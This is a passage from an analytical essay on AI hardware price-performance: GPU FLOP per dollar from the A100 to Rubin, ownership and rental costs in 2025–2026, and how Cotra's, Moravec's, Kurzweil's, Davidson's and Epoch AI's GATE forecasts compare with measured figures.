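|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 3.1e14 | – | – |
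| H100 | 2022 | 9.9e14 | 2.0e15 | – |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.3e15 | 4.5e15 | 1.4e16 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4.0e15 | 1.8e16 | 3.5e16 |

(A dash means that the chip has no floating-point circuits for that format. The B300 row is for a standard server, in which the chip runs slightly slower than in the GB300.)

According to Tom's Hardware, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell when training with 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, it is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200. If a Rubin GPU cost 1.6 times as much as a GB200, a 16-bit training operation would cost the same on either, and a 4-bit one would cost less than half as much on Rubin. NVIDIA also advertises 5e16 operations per second for Rubin in 4-bit inference (running a finished model), but the lower training figure is the relevant one for forecasting training costs.

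Between the A100 and Rubin, training speed in the shortest available number format rose about 113-fold. Faster 16-bit arithmetic contributed a factor of 13, and the move from 16 to 4 bits contributed the remaining factor of almost 9. Counted in doublings, nearly half of the gain therefore came from shorter formats and the extra circuitry NVIDIA gave them.

Gains from shorter number formats are running out, with only two halvings left after 4 bits. The MIT researchers add that converting a model to very short numbers takes extra computation, and that the best method often depends on the task. Manufacturers can still reassign parts of the chip that AI developers do not need, as NVIDIA did when it cut most of the B300's 64-bit circuits, but they can remove those circuits only once. The researchers doubt that the rates they measured will continue, because much of the progress came from short-term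 solutions such as these and joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU.

If formats stopped shrinking at 4 bits, growth would depend on better transistors, better designs and lower prices. The 16-bit row of the A100 comparison gives a rough estimate of that slower rate, at 3.3 years per doubling. This may be somewhat pessimistic, because NVIDIA could have made its chips faster at 16 bits if it had given less space to shorter formats.

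### Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic

All of these estimates use peak speeds, so they leave out how memory limits utilisation. In the MIT data, 16-bit speed grew by 32.5% a year relative to memory bandwidth. At that rate, a new chip must perform about four times as many operations on each byte it fetches as a chip from five years earlier to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by 7.8% a year and memory size per dollar by 9.0%, which means doubling times of about nine and eight years. Programs limited by memory therefore become cheaper to run far more slowly than the headline trends suggest. Training large models is less affected than many other uses because it can apply the same weights to many examples at once. Even so, a fall in utilisation could make FLOP per dollar grow more slowly than FLOP/s per dollar.

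Shorter formats help here too, since a 4-bit number takes a quarter of the bandwidth of a 16-bit one. Rubin also breaks the trend. Its bandwidth is 22 terabytes per second against 7.7 for the B300, a larger increase than in its 16-bit speed. But its memory capacity is 288 gigabytes, only slightly more than the 270 that the MIT researchers list for the B300. They also warn that a shortage of memory chips is raising prices, which could make the extra bandwidth expensive.

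### Growth over five years

Between the A100 and the GB300, price-performance grew about 4.3-fold in bit-operations per dollar, doubling every 2.4 years. That is very close to Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years, which gives 4-fold growth over five years. Five-year growth would be 5.2-fold at the 2.1-year doubling time in Epoch AI's 2023 study and 7.7-fold at the 1.7-year doubling time in its sales-weighted study.

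The sales-weighted rate overstates improvement over the whole period because it starts after a weak generation. In early 2023, the H100 offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, although it was more than two years newer. The GB200 offered about 90% more than the H100 when it went on sale in late 2024. However, many buyers in 2020 probably still chose the V100, which was worse value than the A100, so average performance per dollar spent may have risen more than 4.3-fold.

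Growth of 7.7-fold is slightly less than double growth of 4-fold. This gap is much smaller than the 9.5-fold correction Cotra made to her starting level in 2022, but it would widen to a factor of about 14 after twenty years if the two rates continued.

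## What does a training operation cost now, and was the forecast for 2025 right?

In 2025, a large company that owned NVIDIA H100s paid about a dollar for every 1e18 useful 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP), counting servers, networking, buildings and electricity as well as the chips. In 2020 dollars, that is about 1.2e18 FLOP per dollar. In 2020, Cotra forecast 4e17 for 2025, and in 2022 she raised that to 3.8e18. The first forecast was about three times too low and the second about three times too high. Companies that rented their chips got less compute for their money, while those that trained in 8-bit arithmetic or designed their own chips could get more.

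### The H100 on its own

An H100 has a dense 16-bit peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 3.7e22 useful operations in three years. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000, that comes to 1.4e18 FLOP per dollar for the chip alone. Renting the same chip for $2 an hour would give 7.1e17 FLOP per dollar, about half as much.

The 40% utilisation is realistic for a very large training run. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports tests on up to 2,304 H100s. For a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 chips, utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December, purely because NVIDIA improved its software. The larger Llama 3 405B also reached about 54% in these tests. But when Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, utilisation was only 41%, and 38% in a later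 stage with longer texts. The SemiAnalysis tests used NVIDIA's scripts and reference cluster, so 54% is probably close to the best a developer could achieve at the time.

### What a buyer pays beyond the chip

A chip needs a server, a network to connect it to thousands of others, and a building with power and cooling. Patel and Nishball put the price of an eight-GPU H100 server at about $190,000 in August 2025 for a typical hyperscaler, a company such as Microsoft or Amazon that runs the largest cloud data centres. That is $23,750 per GPU, less than Epoch AI's price for the chip alone, which suggests that the biggest buyers get a discount. Networking, storage and other equipment add $60,000 per server, bringing the total to $31,250 per GPU.

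They put the full cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.42 per GPU-hour, excluding any rental company's profit. We can roughly break this down by assuming the equipment lasts four years. Their energy measurements imply that each GPU draws about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and the rest of the cluster. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 18 cents an hour.

| Part of the cost | Dollars per GPU-hour | Share |
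|---|---|---|
| Server, including the GPU | 0.68 | 48% |
| Networking, storage and other equipment | 0.21 | 15% |
| Electricity | 0.18 | 13% |
| Building, maintenance and cost of capital (the remainder) | 0.35 | 25% |

(The shares add to more than 100% because of rounding.)

The cost of capital is the interest on a loan, or the return the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. An owner who needs 10% a year on $31,250 has to recover about $1.12 an hour over four years, rather than the $0.89 needed to recover the purchase price alone. The extra 23 cents would use up most of the amount in the last row. Forecasters who divide a chip's price by its service life leave this cost out.

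Wccftech reported a similar estimate by the investment bank Morgan Stanley for a 100-megawatt data centre. The bank assumes that the building and its infrastructure cost $660 million and last ten years, or $66 million a year, and that the GPUs cost up to $2.27 billion and last four years, or up to $568 million a year. It puts the total for a site full of Blackwell GB200s at $807 million, apparently per year. If the $2.27 billion figure is for this site, GPUs account for about 70% of the total, the building and infrastructure for 8%, and electricity and other running costs for the remaining 21%. At Patel and Nishball's price for GB200 servers, $2.27 billion would buy about 53,000 GPUs, making the total cost about $1.74 per GPU-hour.

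At $1.42 an hour and 40% utilisation, an H100 delivers 1.0e18 FLOP per dollar, about 30% less than the figure calculated from the chip's price alone. An estimate for a real model is close to this. Patel and Nishball calculate that training Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) would cost $29.1 million at the utilisation they measured. By the usual rule of six operations per token for each of the model's 405 billion parameters, the run takes about 3.6e25 FLOP, which gives 1.25e18 FLOP per dollar. On the 2,304 GPUs in the test, the run would take about eleven months. At the 41% utilisation that Meta achieved with 16,000 GPUs, it would take about two months but cost $38 million, about a third more, which gives 9.5e17 FLOP per dollar.

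### What Blackwell changed

NVIDIA sells the GB200 in racks of 72 GPUs. In August 2025, a rack cost a hyperscaler $3.1 million, or $3.9 million (about $54,000 per GPU) with networking and storage. Patel and Nishball estimated that owning a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much as owning an H100, or roughly $2.27 an hour. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, the GB200 performs 2.5e15 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, which is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At equal utilisation, it therefore delivers 1.6e18 FLOP per dollar, 58% more than the H100.

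However, developers could not yet count on GB200s reaching the same utilisation as H100s. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks, and that developers were still using H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs for their biggest models. The copper links between GPUs in a rack kept failing even after long testing, and operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. If these problems had kept GB200 utilisation at 25%, the GB200 would have been no cheaper per operation than an H100 at 40%. Patel and Nishball expected the software to improve considerably by the end of the year, so 1.6e18 is a better estimate for a mature GB200 cluster than for the average one in 2025.

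Training with 8-bit numbers raises a chip's peak speed more than its useful speed. In Patel and Nishball's tests, H100s reached 40–43% of their 8-bit peak on the two larger models, compared with 54% of their 16-bit peak. Switching to 8 bits therefore made training about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. Meta's run fell short of 54% in 16-bit arithmetic, so a run that large would probably reach less than 40% of the 8-bit peak.

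### The two forecasts against the 2025 figures

Cotra's forecasts are in 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 24% between 2020 and 2025, so a 2020 dollar is worth about $1.24 in 2025 money and buys 1.24 times as many operations as a 2025 dollar. The table applies this correction and assumes 40% utilisation throughout.

| How the developer gets the compute in 2025 | FLOP per 2025 dollar | FLOP per 2020 dollar | Compared with 4e17 | Compared with 3.8e18 |
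|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, rented at $3.50 an hour | 4.1e17 | 5.0e17 | 1.3× | 0.13× |
| H100, rented at $2 | 7.1e17 | 8.8e17 | 2.2× | 0.23× |
| H100, rented at $1.70 | 8.4e17 | 1.0e18 | 2.6× | 0.27× |
| H100, owned at $1.42 | 1.0e18 | 1.2e18 | 3.1× | 0.33× |
| H100, price of the chip alone | 1.4e18 | 1.8e18 | 4.5× | 0.47× |
| GB200, owned at $2.27 | 1.6e18 | 2.0e18 | 4.9× | 0.52× |
| H100, owned, 8-bit | 2.0e18 | 2.5e18 | 6.2× | 0.65× |
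| GB200, owned, 8-bit | 3.2e18 | 3.9e18 | 9.8× | 1.03× |

The price-performance of an owned H100 is almost exactly halfway, in doublings, between Cotra's two forecasts, about a factor of three from each. At her rate of improvement, a factor of three takes about four years, so her first forecast was about four years too pessimistic and her revision about four years too optimistic.

The H100's 16-bit figure stays between the forecasts across a wide range of prices and utilisation rates. It would fall below 4e17 if a developer paid more than $4.40 an hour at 40% utilisation, or got only 18% utilisation from a chip rented at $2. Some customers probably did pay that much in early 2025, because Amazon still charged $3 to $4 after cutting its H100 price by about 44% that June, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared*. But no one training a large model needed to pay the list price.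 At 54% utilisation, the figure would reach 3.8e18 only if an H100 cost 63 cents an hour, less than half of what it cost to own one.

The assumed service life matters more than small differences in price. If an H100 requires $31,250 of equipment and uses 18 cents of electricity an hour, it delivers 9e17 FLOP per 2020 dollar over two years, 1.3e18 over three and 2.3e18 over six, excluding building and capital costs. All three results are between the two forecasts.

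The revision was right only for a developer who owned GB200s and trained on them in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, which nobody had yet done at scale by mid-2025. The lower rows of the table are more relevant than the upper ones, because Cotra counted the switch to 8 bits and used large buyers' prices, and in those rows the revision is closer than the original forecast. The original forecast was closer for 16-bit training on rented H100s.

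One likely reason the revision was too high is that it matches the price of a chip rather than the cost of a cluster. Epoch AI's figures imply prices of about $12,000 for an A100 and $37,000 for a GB200. Counting only the chip's price, and assuming 40% utilisation over three years, an A100 delivers 9.8e17 FLOP per dollar, nearly the same as Cotra's revised level for 2020, and a GB200 delivers 3.1e18 FLOP per 2020 dollar. Cotra's revision was therefore fairly accurate as a forecast of chip prices. She started from rental prices but assumed discounts for large buyers so deep that they effectively removed every cost beyond the chip.

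For an owned H100, the forecasting tournament was closer than Cotra. The chip delivered less than twice the tournament's median forecast for 2024, which was 7e17 FLOP per dollar, and only a third of Cotra's revised figure. Hadshar and *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* both judged Cotra's 3.8e18 more accurate because they compared it with Epoch AI's 4.2e18. But that appears to be the peak-speed figure for AMD's gaming card, with no allowance for utilisation or for anything except the card. The tournament's accuracy may be partly luck, since the organisers had asked for the retail price of speed on the cheapest widely used processor, not for the cost of training.

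Astral Codex Ten later judged that Cotra had been "pretty close" on FLOP per dollar, according to a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. That is fair by the standards of her model, although a threefold error would be a serious mistake in a company's budget.

### Why a better chip may not make compute much cheaper

NVIDIA sets its prices by what customers will pay, so it can keep part of the gain from a better design. Measured in doublings, the GB200's higher cost offsets about half of its speed improvement over the H100. Some of the added cost reflects real expenses, since a GB200 uses 1,200 watts to the H100's 700 and contains more silicon and memory.

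NVIDIA reported a gross margin of about 75% for its 2025 financial year, so its products sold for about four times what they cost to make. If NVIDIA earned that margin on a whole H100 server and gave it up, the server would cost about $6,000 per GPU instead of $23,750. Ownership would then cost about 91 cents an hour instead of $1.42, and a dollar would buy a little over 1.5 times as much compute. This probably overstates the gain, because other companies supply many of the server's parts, though the owner would also save on interest. The gain would equal less than two years of progress at Cotra's rate.

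Google and Amazon avoid NVIDIA's margin by designing their own chips. On Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the performance per dollar of the H100. The two chips have similar peak speeds, which implies that Google pays only a little over $4,000 for each TPU. At that price, the rest of the data centre costs more than the chip. If a TPU needs the same $7,500 of networking, storage and other equipment as an H100, Google's advantage falls to about 2.5-fold. If it also needs as much electricity, building space and finance, the advantage falls to about 1.5-fold. TPUs probably need less of all these, so the true figure is likely to be between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold. Google would then have been getting 1.9e18 to 3.1e18 FLOP per 2020 dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, excluding the cost of designing the chip. Cotra's revision was closer for Google than for most other developers.

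Google's cloud customers get some of this saving. Renting a pod of v6e chips costs 40–50% less on average than renting a GB200 rack, according to Wccftech. But the two systems have different numbers of chips, so this comparison does not give the saving per operation.

Scarcity can also keep compute expensive. When customers want more chips than manufacturers can deliver, owners of older chips have no reason to lower their rents. A better chip then increases the total work buyers can do, but renters may get no more work per dollar until supply catches up.

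### Rental prices from 2023 to 2026

H100 rental prices fell steeply for two years and then rose again. *Understanding Nvidia's Upcoming Price Increase for H100 GPU Rentals* (Miller, 2026) reports that they dropped from about $8 an hour to between $1 and $2 in 2025. The $8 figure is weakly documented. Prices for late 2025 are better known, though they varied widely between sellers. IntuitionLabs found that smaller clouds charged $1.49 to $2.99 an hour when Amazon and Google charged $3 to $4.

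SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks the price of one-year GPU rental contracts, using a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers that it checks against actual deals. Contract prices are a better guide to training costs than posted hourly prices, because most GPU rental is under contracts of six months or longer. The one-year contract price fell to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose almost 40% to $2.35 by March 2026.

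Other sources cover prices later in the year. The Russian technology site ixbt cites figures from the price tracker Silicon Data in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) ("What GPU depreciation?"). LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) covers an index from Ornn, which also plans futures contracts on GPU rental prices.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
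|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| January 2026 | just under $2 | Silicon Data |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| 25 May 2026 | $2.94, a record | Ornn |
| August 2026 | approaching $3 | Silicon Data |

SemiAnalysis writes that before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall as cloud companies installed Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply. But demand for running AI models grew faster than supply, driven especially by coding assistants and by systems in which several AI agents work on a task at once. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some were paying Amazon $14 an hour for a B200, a Blackwell chip. Owners renewed H100 contracts at the price they had charged two or three years earlier.

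The indices show that rents rose in 2026, but they differ on when and by how much. On Ornn's index, a B200 cost $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz, whereas Silicon Data put the price at just under $5 in January. A second ixbt report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) ("AI brings old Nvidia graphics cards back into service"), describes Ornn's H100 price falling by about 23% in the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis's contract price was rising. Short-term rents can fall while longer contracts get more expensive, so forecasters who start from a rental price need to know which kind they are using.

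Between January and October 2026, rents on Ornn's index rose 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The second ixbt report attributes increases of 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200 to the same firm. It may have confused the rise since January with another Andreessen Horowitz comparison, which found rents 9% to 143% higher than they would be if each chip lost value evenly over six years. The increases in the ixbt report cover exactly that range.

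Posted prices show the same split between new and old chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives the median hourly price across 75 cloud providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, it rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released in 2024 or later, and from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and H100. For older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The rise for the newest chips partly reflects a change in which chips were on offer, since providers had hardly any Blackwell chips to rent in October 2024.

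Rental price increases in 2026 cancelled out the gain from a generation of chips. At 40% utilisation, an H100 on a one-year contract delivered 8.4e17 16-bit operations per dollar in October 2025, while a B200 rented for $5.50 to $5.80 an hour delivered about 5.7e17 in August 2026. In 2020 dollars, the B200 figure is roughly 7e17, which is slightly above Cotra's original forecast for 2026 but about a seventh of her revised one.

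Companies that owned their chips did not face this increase. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts a hyperscaler's cost of ownership in July 2026 at $1.17 an hour for an H100 and $1.86 for a GB200. At 40% utilisation, the GB200 delivers 1.9e18 FLOP per dollar, more than three times as much as the rented B200. In late 2025, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost only about 20% more than owning one. The cost of training compute therefore depended much more on whether a company owned or rented its chips in 2026 than it had in 2025.

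High rents also lengthen a chip's useful life. When new chips are cheap and plentiful, an owner may retire an old one after three years because a newer chip would earn more from the same electricity and floor space. In 2026, cloud companies could still rent out six-year-old A100s, at higher prices than in January. If H100s also stay in use for six years instead of three, their owners will get almost 1.8 times as much compute per dollar by the earlier calculation. But the extra compute comes in years four to six, so it does little for a developer who wants to train a large model this year.

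### The memory shortage of 2026

AI servers need a lot of memory, both next to the GPU and for the CPUs that support it. Memory prices rose for several quarters, then jumped in January 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for about four times their level of a year earlier for LPDDR5 and about five times for DDR5.

Server makers responded by raising AI server prices much more than the extra cost of the memory, to protect themselves against further increases. Some cloud companies then postponed or cancelled new clusters because the rent they expected no longer justified the price. The shortage also raised rents indirectly, by keeping new chips off the market while demand was growing. SemiAnalysis does not give a percentage for the rise in server prices, and its July estimate of what a GB200 costs a hyperscaler is lower than the 2025 figure.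 The largest buyers may have avoided most of the increase, or the two estimates may assume different kinds of buyer.

Prices for complete servers did rise in China, where US export controls also limit the supply of NVIDIA chips. In September 2026, the price of an H200 server rose on three occasions within a month, to 5.45 million yuan, according to *H200 SXM outright purchase price rises for three consecutive sessions* by the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market (SMM). SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that a seller offered an H100 server for 3.4 million yuan. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is nearly $490,000, about two and a half times the American price a year earlier, though SMM warns that a single quote may not represent the market.

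Chinese rents had risen much less than that price would suggest. In October, a provider in eastern China asked 84,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on a five-year contract, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That is 14.58 yuan, or about $2.10, per GPU-hour. At that rent, a buyer who paid 3.4 million yuan for a server would need more than three years to recover the price, excluding electricity costs.

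## What have other compute-based forecasts assumed?

Other forecasts have treated hardware differently from Cotra's, which assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years up to a ceiling of 1e24. Before her, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated when a fixed sum of money would buy a machine as powerful as a brain. Later forecasters have made hardware progress depend on research spending, or have counted chips instead of dollars.

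### What $1,000 would buy in 2020

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have enough computing power to match the human brain in the 2020s. A chapter of his book from the same year, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), estimated the brain's power from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

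The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 performed a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars, or very roughly 100 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS per $1,000 by 2020 from that level would take about twenty doublings in 22 years. Desktop computers probably offered better value, so the forecast required somewhat slower growth.

Kurzweil made a similar forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but assumed that the brain has much more computing power. He estimated 1e26 calculations per second for all living people together, or about 1e16 per person. Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, lists his prediction that $1,000 would buy 1e16 calculations per second in 2020. But he did not expect human-level AI that year. *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?* (2021) reproduces a passage, apparently his, in which the software arrives around 2030.

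Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions are for about the same year and the same amount of money, so both can be tested against the same chips. Moravec's figure is in MIPS and first has to be converted to FLOP/s. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, used a conversion by Sandberg and Bostrom under which 2.3 million MIPS is about 1e12 FLOP/s. At that rate, Moravec's 100 million MIPS is about 4.3e13 FLOP/s.

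| Prediction or chip | Year | Operations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's prediction | about 2020 | 4.3e13 |
| Kurzweil's prediction | 2020 | 1e16 |
| A100 at $12,000, 16-bit | 2020 | 2.6e13 |
| H100 at $30,000, 16-bit | 2022 | 3.3e13 |
| Radeon RX 7600 at $270, 32-bit | 2023 | 7.9e13 |

Moravec's forecast, made more than twenty years ahead, was right to within a factor of two. The match depends on how instructions are converted to floating-point operations. If one instruction counts as one operation, his target is 1e14 and the RX 7600 falls about 20% short, although correcting for inflation since 1998 would more than make up the difference. A graphics card is also not a complete computer, and its peak speed applies only to work it can do in parallel.

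Kurzweil predicted almost 400 times the price-performance of the A100. At Cotra's rate of improvement, hardware would take about 21 years to close that gap. Kurzweil's prediction is still too high if operations are counted in the shortest number format. NVIDIA's 2025 B300 performs 1.4e16 4-bit operations per second, but even at the older GB200's price of $37,000, $1,000 would buy only 3.8e14 operations per second.

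Grace also compared Moravec's graph with prices in 2015. Extrapolating the graph gives about $1 for a billion FLOP/s that year, while AI Impacts estimated $3. The RX 7600 provides a billion FLOP/s for 1.3 cents. If the $3 and 1.3-cent prices were comparable, the price would have fallen 240-fold in eight years. That is far faster than any measured GPU trend, so the $3 is probably for a more expensive kind of machine. Moravec later lost confidence in his date. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, by 2009 he expected closing the gap to take another 20 to 30 years, apparently because he thought costs had been falling more slowly since 1990. AI Impacts knew of no evidence for such a slowdown.

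AI Impacts also questioned the choice of $1,000, which has no economic basis. A $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, while a person with the same abilities could earn hundreds of times more. Employers would buy such machines at a far higher price, and so more than a decade earlier on Moravec's curve.

Kurzweil's later price predictions are harder to fit to one curve. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book predicts that $1,000 will buy 1e17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 1e26 by the mid-2040s. Starting from his prediction for 2020, performance per dollar would rise tenfold in the first decade or so, then a billionfold in the next, doubling about every five months in that second period. In the list in Computerwoche, a $1,000 computer in 2030 has 1,000 times the power of a brain. Using his figure of 1e16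 per person, that would be 1e19 calculations per second, a hundred times more than in the book.

Kurzweil justified his forecast with what he called the law of accelerating returns, under which exponential growth continues across changes of technology. He supported it with plots of many trends, such as memory prices, processor speeds and the number of internet hosts. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that he seems to have picked his examples selectively, since he does not mention the many technologies that have not followed the law. A collection of successes cannot show how often such trends fail, and his own price forecast for 2020 was wrong.

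### Davidson: progress depends on research

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, modeled how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. He kept Cotra's idea of a training requirement but dropped the assumption of steady exponential growth in hardware. In his model, FLOP per dollar rises because people and AI systems do research on chips.

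His *Takeoff speeds report* uses a standard equation from growth economics:

growth of FLOP per dollar = r × growth of cumulative research

Cumulative research is the industry's total spending on semiconductor research up to that date, adjusted for inflation. The parameter r is the number of times FLOP per dollar doubles when cumulative research doubles. Davidson's central value is 5.2, so doubling cumulative research would make FLOP per dollar about 37 times as high. Each doubling of FLOP per dollar therefore requires 14% more cumulative research. The model has diminishing returns because this total keeps growing, so each doubling costs 14% more than the one before. A smaller r makes the diminishing returns steeper.

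Davidson estimated r by dividing one growth rate by the other.

| Period | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

These are continuously compounded rates, so 28% means 32% over a full year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. The model therefore gives Cotra's assumption if research keeps growing as it did from 2006 to 2022. This agreement does not independently support her assumption, because the GPU row comes from Epoch AI's 2022 trend and the other rows use prices from her own appendix.

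The two approaches predict different prices when research spending changes, because under a fixed doubling time the price depends only on the date. Davidson expected governments and companies to "wake up" to the value of AI once it could automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, after which spending on hardware research would grow by 17% a year instead of 4% or 5%. He based the 17% on loosely comparable cases, including growth in American defence research in the 1950s (15% a year), space research (36%, from a small base) and NVIDIA's research budget from 2016 to 2021 (19%).

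If cumulative research grew by 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would double about every nine months. But a higher annual budget takes years to change cumulative research, because the total has built up over decades. The table starts with cumulative research growing by 5% a year and leaves out research by AI and physical limits.

| Years after spending accelerates | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar (years) | Total gain | Gain at a fixed 2.5 years |
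|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1× | 1× |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.6× | 4× |
| 10 | 1.1 | 79× | 16× |
| 15 | 0.9 | 2,400× | 64× |

The two assumptions are nearly the same for the first five years, but after fifteen they differ by a factor of almost 40. Davidson worried that his version was too slow, because spending might jump at once instead of growing smoothly, though he also doubted that the industry could spend so much new money well.

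*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* models hardware research as the output of capital, human labour, computing power and the share of tasks that AI has automated, which grows as AI becomes more capable. If AI can do half of the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, so research output at least doubles. This gain multiplies the gain from spending, so a doubling from each quadruples research output. Laboratories and machines still limit the total. According to Open Philanthropy's published summary, Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour without more equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. The boost also fades over time, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner.

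Two limits stop the growth. Research spending can reach at most 3% of world output in the full report and 1% in the summary. Also, r falls towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches its physical limit, so extra research eventually achieves nothing. Davidson extrapolated the past relation between spending and results without studying how much room current chips have left to improve, and called his numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

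The result depends heavily on which research counts. Davidson counted research spending across the whole semiconductor industry. That spending grew slowly, so each extra dollar appears to have achieved a great deal. NVIDIA's research budget grew by 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. If cumulative research spending on AI chips grew at that rate, the same 28% growth in FLOP per dollar implies an r of only 2. Research growth of 17% a year would then double FLOP per dollar every two years instead of every nine months. An r of 2 is probably too low, because NVIDIA relies on research by its suppliers, but the nine-month figure depends on counting the whole industry's research. Davidson thought narrow chip research was more relevant in the short term and the whole field more relevant over decades.

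His model also predicts that price-performance would improve more and more slowly during the 2020s, before the boom, because growth in cumulative research was slowing. The doubling times measured since 2020, which range from 1.7 to 2.6 years, do not show this slowdown. Davidson had warned that the narrower definition could reverse this prediction. The recent surge in AI investment does not easily explain the discrepancy, since in his model a surge takes more than ten years to have its full effect.

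### GATE: a similar equation with weaker effects

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how AI automation might change the world economy. A simulated planner decides how much to spend on chips, research and everything else so as to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. Davidson had simply assumed how fast spending would rise. The hardware equation is:

growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ × (remaining room / initial room)

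H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware performs, and I is annual spending on hardware research. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ, 0.077 by default, makes progress harder as hardware improves, and λ, 0.14 by default, determines how strongly progress responds to spending. The last factor is the number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling, divided by the number at the start.

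GATE starts in 2025 and assumes that a dollar of hardware can initially perform 1e18 operations per year, based on an H100 that performs 1e15 operations per second and costs $30,000 to $40,000. The model retires about 30% of chips each year, so the average chip lasts a little over three years. At 40% utilisation, a dollar of hardware performs about 1.3e18 useful operations over its life, close to the 1.4e18 calculated earlier from the chip's price in 2025. Price-performance initially grows at 27.5% a year, doubling every 2.5 years, and spending starts at $100 billion a year.

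Spending matters much less in Epoch AI's model than in Davidson's. With λ at 0.14, ten times as much annual research raises the growth rate by only 38%. Keeping growth at 27.5% requires spending to rise by about 15% a year, even far from the ceiling, whereas Davidson's model needs cumulative research to grow by only a little over 5%. The results differ because Epoch AI took Davidson's value of 5.2, which he had measured in dollars, as the return to researchers' labour, and then assumed that a given percentage rise in spending increases labour by only about a third of that percentage.

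GATE caps hardware price-performance at 1e23 operations per year per dollar, using a method Epoch AI took from Davidson. The method multiplies the estimated limit for CMOS chips, about 5e15 operations per joule, by the energy a dollar would buy if electricity fell to one cent per kilowatt-hour. The result is about 1e24 operations per dollar, the same as Cotra's ceiling. Epoch AI spread this over ten years of use to get the annual figure.

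The energy limit is for 4-bit numbers, but the starting level counts 16-bit operations. Using the 16-bit limit that Epoch AI mentions in the same passage, 3e14 operations per joule, would lower the ceiling to about 1e22. The calculation also does not include a separate cost for the chips. Epoch AI lets users set the ceiling anywhere from 1e21 to 1e25, a range wide enough to account for both problems.

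Cotra's forecast and GATE have about the same ceiling on FLOP per dollar, but growth slows earlier in GATE, so its forecast for the 2040s is lower. Cotra's logistic curve barely slows until FLOP per dollar is within a factor of ten of its limit. In GATE, the growth rate falls from the start and has halved by the time hardware is halfway to the ceiling on a log scale. If research spending is just enough to keep the underlying growth at 27.5%, FLOP per dollar rises about 180-fold in 25 years in GATE, compared with about 1,000-fold on Cotra's curve.

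GATE also separates the quality of chips from the price of buying many at once. Factories take years to build, so the cost of adding chips rises more than proportionally with the speed of expansion. In a boom, buyers can get fewer operations per dollar even while H keeps improving, much as renters did in 2026.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

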